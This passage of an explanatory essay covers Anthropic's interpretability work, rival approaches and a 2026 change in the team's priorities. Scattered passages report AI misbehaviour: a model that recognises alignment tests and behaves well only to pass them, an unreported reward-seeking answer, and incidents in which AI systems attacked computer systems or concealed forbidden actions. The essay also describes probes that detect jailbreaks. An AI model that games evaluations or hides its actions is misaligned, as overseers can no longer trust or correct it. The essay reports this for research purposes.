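where $q_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the token that is looking, $k_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on the token it looks at, $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the features' directions, and $W$ is a matrix belonging to the head. Researchers can therefore list the pairs of features that raise or lower the score.

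Researchers asked Claude whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. One set of attention heads responded when the colour fitted the banana, and another when it didn't. Adding a "red" feature and turning down a "yellow" one at the input to these heads changed Claude's answer from yes to no, although the word in the question was still "yellow". The researchers had expected Claude to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads helped Claude check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that it had first worked out the sum.

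Kamath and colleagues took this as support for the view that models use distinct mechanisms to produce answers and to check them. If so, Claude uses one mechanism to say that bananas are yellow and another to judge that the statement "bananas are yellow" is true. In the banana case, they traced only the checking mechanism.

In an interview for a January 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article by Will Douglas Heaven, Batson compared a model that gives contradictory answers to a book. If a book lists pizza as the best food on one page and pasta on a later page, it would be odd to ask what the book really thinks, because a book is only a collection of pages. The model may likewise be drawing on different parts of itself for each answer, with no single opinion behind them.

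The book comparison is hard to reconcile with Batson's picture of the model as a plant growing towards the sun. The parts of a plant depend on one another and keep a single organism alive, whereas the pages of a book don't have to agree. Training rewards a model for predicting each text well, and the model may do this with mechanisms that don't share information. But the features Claude shares across languages and the addition feature it reuses show that it is more integrated than the pages of a book. Organisms aren't perfectly unified either. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they can't see. The case for dissecting models therefore still holds, and the book comparison mainly weakens the assumption that whatever researchers find in one part of Claude, such as a belief or a value, belongs to Claude as a whole.

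### How much the microscope misses

Batson's spoken estimate is that the method works on 40 per cent of prompts. The paper gives a lower figure, about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, because it uses a stricter standard, "satisfying insight". The published cases are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist in particular examples, not as estimates of how common those mechanisms are.

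The team had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Each graph explains only one output token, so it suits a one-word answer better than an argument several paragraphs long. Interpreting a graph took one to a few hours, even for a short prompt. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work, as they describe on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

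The method is weakest on unusual prompts, the cases Batson most wanted to examine. The transcoder can show only computations it has learned features for, and it is less likely to have features for obscure names or disguised language. When those features are missing, error terms that nobody can interpret dominate the graph.

Attention remains hard to interpret even after the July work. Kamath and colleagues can explain why a head gives a high score to one token, but they have no automatic way to find the effects that keep it from attending to others. They also had to replace the transcoders with autoencoders, which made the steps through the feed-forward layers harder to trace. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Batson, introduced an interactive tool for studying individual heads.

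The strength of the interventions is another reason for caution. In the pre-eclampsia case, the push was twice the features' original strength. The synonym features needed about four times their natural strength before Claude's answer changed, and the team used six times. Batson suggested that backup mechanisms may be the reason. Or the features may capture only part of the real mechanism, and the extra force makes up for the rest. Lindsey and colleagues suspected this in the case of the invented athlete, where in one test activating the features for unknown names didn't stop Claude from answering a question about Michael Jordan. Excessive force alone would be more likely to produce nonsense than the name of the right capital, so the successful swaps still show that a feature can change an answer. They don't show how much it contributes at its ordinary strength.

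### The microprocessor test

A 2017 paper on brain research, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, raises a broader worry about experiments of this kind. In it, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 from the 1970s. They ran three video games on a simulation of the chip and removed transistors one at a time. A little under half of the removals made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games from working. Some of the rest stopped only one game.

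A neuroscientist who didn't know how the chip worked might have concluded that it contained transistors for *Donkey Kong*. Those transistors actually did simple, general jobs that the game happened to need, such as helping to add numbers. Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns in the transistors' activity and for links between that activity and the brightness of the screen. They found plenty of structure, but it didn't give them a satisfactory account of how the chip processes information.

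Batson's usual point about the advantages of studying models doesn't answer this, because Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with their simulated chip. Their methods of analysis were the problem, even with perfect access to the chip.

The work on Claude goes further than removing parts and seeing what breaks. The California swap tested a specific prediction about what the model would do with a different part in place. The addition feature is an even better reply, because the researchers looked at what it did across many kinds of text. Had they studied only sums, they might have labeled it a part for answering arithmetic questions, much as someone might name a transistor after *Donkey Kong*. Easier experiments let researchers test a feature in many more situations, which makes a wrong label easier to catch.

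Jonas and Kording could check their results against the known workings of a chip. Nobody has an independent account of how Claude works, but researchers can build small models whose workings they know and run the same tools on them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes such a test on a toy model that performs logical operations. The transcoder could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gave the right output but hid the intermediate steps. The usual penalty for using many features encouraged this mistake. The study also found preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

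For the Dallas prompt, this distortion would tend to hide a real step through Texas rather than create a false one, and the swaps in the original model independently support that step. The direct arrows from Dallas to Austin are less certain, because they may be a real shortcut in Claude or may partly result from using a transcoder that can skip layers.

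## Criticism, rival approaches and Batson's call for theory in 2026

In the January 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article where Batson compared a model to a book, he also called his team's work "very much a biological type of analysis". Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in the same article that he thought the attempt to explain models completely had not gone well. He also objected that researchers using Anthropic's method learn about the imitation they build rather than the model that people use.

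### What an imitation can teach

Nanda is right that an attribution graph describes a replacement model, which can reach the same answer as the original by a different route. His objection would be decisive if Batson's team had stopped at the graph, but they used it to choose experiments, such as swapping California for Texas, and ran them inside Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

The objection still applies to everything the team did not test this way, and the researchers changed only a few groups of features in each graph. They also can't use an intervention to check for a mechanism that the imitation left out, because they don't know it is there.

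### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

Nanda used to share the ambition he now criticises. He told 80,000 Hours about a small model he studied early on, which did modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). By examining its parameters, he discovered that it used Fourier transforms, in effect turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. At the time, he thought researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model. He has since gone from seeing "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal". He no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because the deception could always be in the part that nobody understands.

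In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had moved away from complete reverse-engineering and towards problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress towards the larger goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and design new ones only if those fail.

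Their main example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The team could do this without knowing how Claude recognises a test.

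Nanda and colleagues also criticised their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had judged each new version by how accurately it reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, without knowing what a better score meant. When they finally tried the features on practical tasks, the results were disappointing. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

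One of the simpler rivals was the probe, a classifier trained directly on a model's activations. On 80,000 Hours, Nanda described using probes to detect harmful requests disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The model often helped with such requests, but its activations still represented them as harmful. A probe could detect this, and it used little enough compute to run on every conversation.

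None of this is an argument against the comparison with biology, which Nanda makes himself. On the same podcast, he likened training to evolution. Batson had already said that nobody should expect the field to be "solved". The two differ over what to aim for and how complete an explanation has to be before it is worth the effort. Batson treats a well-tested mechanism as a result in its own right, whereas Nanda wants to know whether it helps with a problem that a simpler tool can't handle.

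A commenter on the DeepMind post thought this attitude would put researchers off the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict what their theories would be good for. The example is limited evidence, because it considers only two people whose curiosity succeeded. Nanda and colleagues also leave room for curiosity-driven projects, provided that researchers limit their time and eventually test their findings on a proxy task. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more practical objection, which is that interpretability takes a lot of resources. If it has to compete on every task with methods that need fewer, only the work that wins those comparisons will survive, and that may not be the work that produces understanding.

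### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Batson and Nanda both turned to sparse autoencoders because they assumed that a network's own neurons are too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption was wrong. He had helped to establish it himself. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the car signal stored in the dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

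Their model was InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The researchers who first studied it could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader categories. One neuron might cover many kinds of car in a small network, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks packed unrelated concepts together when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the most confusing, and they were not.

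The figures for language models are less certain. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. By contrast, in a 2023 Anthropic study that Batson co-wrote, the median neuron in a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

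He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. He calls this process recursive generalization and compares it to a branch putting out smaller branches.

If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the deployed model directly, and Nanda's complaint about imitations no longer applies. There would also be much less reason to build replacement models, which are meant to supply the readable units that the network was thought to lack. Batson's comparison with biology would still work quite well. Neurons with recognisable functions are more like cells than features are, because they exist whether or not anyone trains a second network to find them.

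Other researchers quickly tested parts of the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responded both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. Both times it added the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong.

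The number of neurons involved may be the more serious obstacle. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, he and four co-authors kept only the strongest activations in another Qwen model. With about 8 per cent of the neurons in the parts they tested, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A model's answers can therefore need very long explanations even if its neurons are readable.

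The results may also depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked Goodfire to repeat its tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These are the unfamiliar situations where Batson most wants a microscope, and good results on ordinary text don't show how neurons behave in them.

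### A theory of how the structures arise

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with a different architecture but the same data and size, and got far more readable neurons. It is unclear why. Batson had raised the general form of this question two months earlier in his lecture *Interpretability: From Art Towards Science*, which he gave on 31 August 2026, the opening day of a workshop at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) at UCLA. According to IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026), the organisers included the mathematician Terence Tao and Been Kim of Google DeepMind. The video archive of the US mathematical institutes lists Batson's lecture and Kim's *Changing Shapes* (2026), from the same day.

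Batson said in his abstract that physicists' tools, such as field theory and random matrices, can describe a network before training. A simple case shows why. Suppose a neuron receives $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and each weight $w_i$ is an independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$. Then the neuron's total input follows a bell curve too:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2\right)$$

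One can know this without examining any of the weights. Something close to it holds in successive layers of a very wide network, and field theory helps to calculate the corrections for finite widths. The calculation breaks down with training, because the weights come to depend on the data and on one another.

Batson compared the trained network to a biological system because it has quirks that reflect the world it evolved in, "path dependent accidents of evolution", and robust structures that support complex, general behaviour. The addition feature that Claude reuses in tables and citations looks like one of these robust structures. To show that something is an accident of training, though, a researcher would have to train the model again and see whether it reappeared, because dissecting one finished model can't show this.

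Batson wrote that his team had found many "biological" or even "psychological" phenomena and had matched some of them to particular vectors, subspaces and matrices. But he said the field lacked a strong theory of which aspects of the data, the model and the optimisation produce these phenomena. He proposed working towards such a theory through concrete problems that suit mathematics and toy models, and so moving from "artisanal analysis of model mechanism towards a science of emergence".

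Batson's 2026 call for theory keeps his 2025 comparison of a trained model to something like an organism, but amends the advice that went with it. In the Stanford lecture, he had set aside the physicist's interest in training dynamics and treated a model's growth during training as something researchers had little access to, which left them the finished plant to dissect. In 2026 he made that growth a subject for research. Biologists similarly added embryology and the theory of evolution to anatomy without giving up dissection. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had already made a similar call, arguing for a physics perspective to complement the biological one.

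Toy models suit this work because researchers can train them hundreds of times. With Nanda's modular addition model, for example, a researcher can change the data or the architecture and see whether the same algorithm appears. It is much less clear whether the answers carry over to a model like Claude, and Batson describes a path towards a theory in his abstract without claiming to have one. Untrained networks are also useful as controls. IPAM warned in its announcement that they can produce explanations that look compelling but are uninformative, so if a method finds equally convincing structure before and after training, the researcher is probably reading that structure into the network.

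### Turning activations into text

Meanwhile, Batson's colleagues had been developing a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary prose. It needs no theory of mechanisms and doesn't split the model into parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write these descriptions. Anthropic published the paper in May, and Batson was one of its 20 authors.

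The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains the reason for the second copy. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers can't mark a description right or wrong, but they can check whether it contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

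This formula doesn't require readable prose, and two copies of the model with no extra training produced nonsense. The team therefore first trained both on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this step the pair explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the main training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made little difference to the reconstruction, which suggests that the two copies weren't passing information in a private code.

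Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the carrot rhyme again, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description of the model's activations already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned both versions of the description back into vectors, and added the difference to the original model's activations. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd. Still, the experiment shows planning in a newer Claude model, using a tool that doesn't rely on the 2025 replacement model.

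Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change may just have encouraged Claude to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't name an answer. The team asked Claude for a random odd number but left a line of code in its instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward. Claude answered 42 and didn't mention the reward. The researchers then edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the edit to steer Claude. This changed what Claude took the situation to be, and it gave odd numbers more often than it did after random steering of the same kind.

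The tool has also helped researchers trace a model's odd behavior to its training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the tool's descriptions suggested that Claude had decided the user was "really" a Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for and found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

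A natural language autoencoder describes the contents of one activation, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Unlike an attribution graph, it doesn't show how earlier layers produced those contents or what later layers do with them. Batson had complained in 2025 that a dictionary of features "just gives you the what", and the autoencoder has the same limitation, though its descriptions are fuller. Those descriptions can also include invented details. When Claude read about Korean historical records, the description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

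The two methods can work together. In one test, the researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions, which took seconds to read, suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers then tested this hypothesis with an attribution graph, a slower method, which supported it by showing that the model drew more strongly on its own earlier answer than on the calculator's.

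### The team's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from the agenda behind the 2025 papers. Lindsey, the lead author of the biology paper, wrote the statement, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), and Batson did not sign it. Lindsey described the old aim as fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating activations into text was working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it, but not yet well enough to rely on them as a main defence.

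Part of the urgency comes from the models. Developers have been able to catch problems by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey also pointed to real incidents in which Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they may not be able to learn this from its own account.

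The team thus moved closer to the position Nanda and colleagues took a year earlier, and conceded much of Nanda's first criticism. But Lindsey still supported basic science, particularly the study of how models think, at several levels of abstraction, and of how training generalises. Generalisation matters in practice because, Lindsey wrote, alignment training often generalises poorly, with attempts to shape Claude's character changing its behaviour only in narrow contexts. To predict when that will happen, the team would need a theory of how training data produces lasting structures in a model, much like the one Batson had told the mathematicians was missing.
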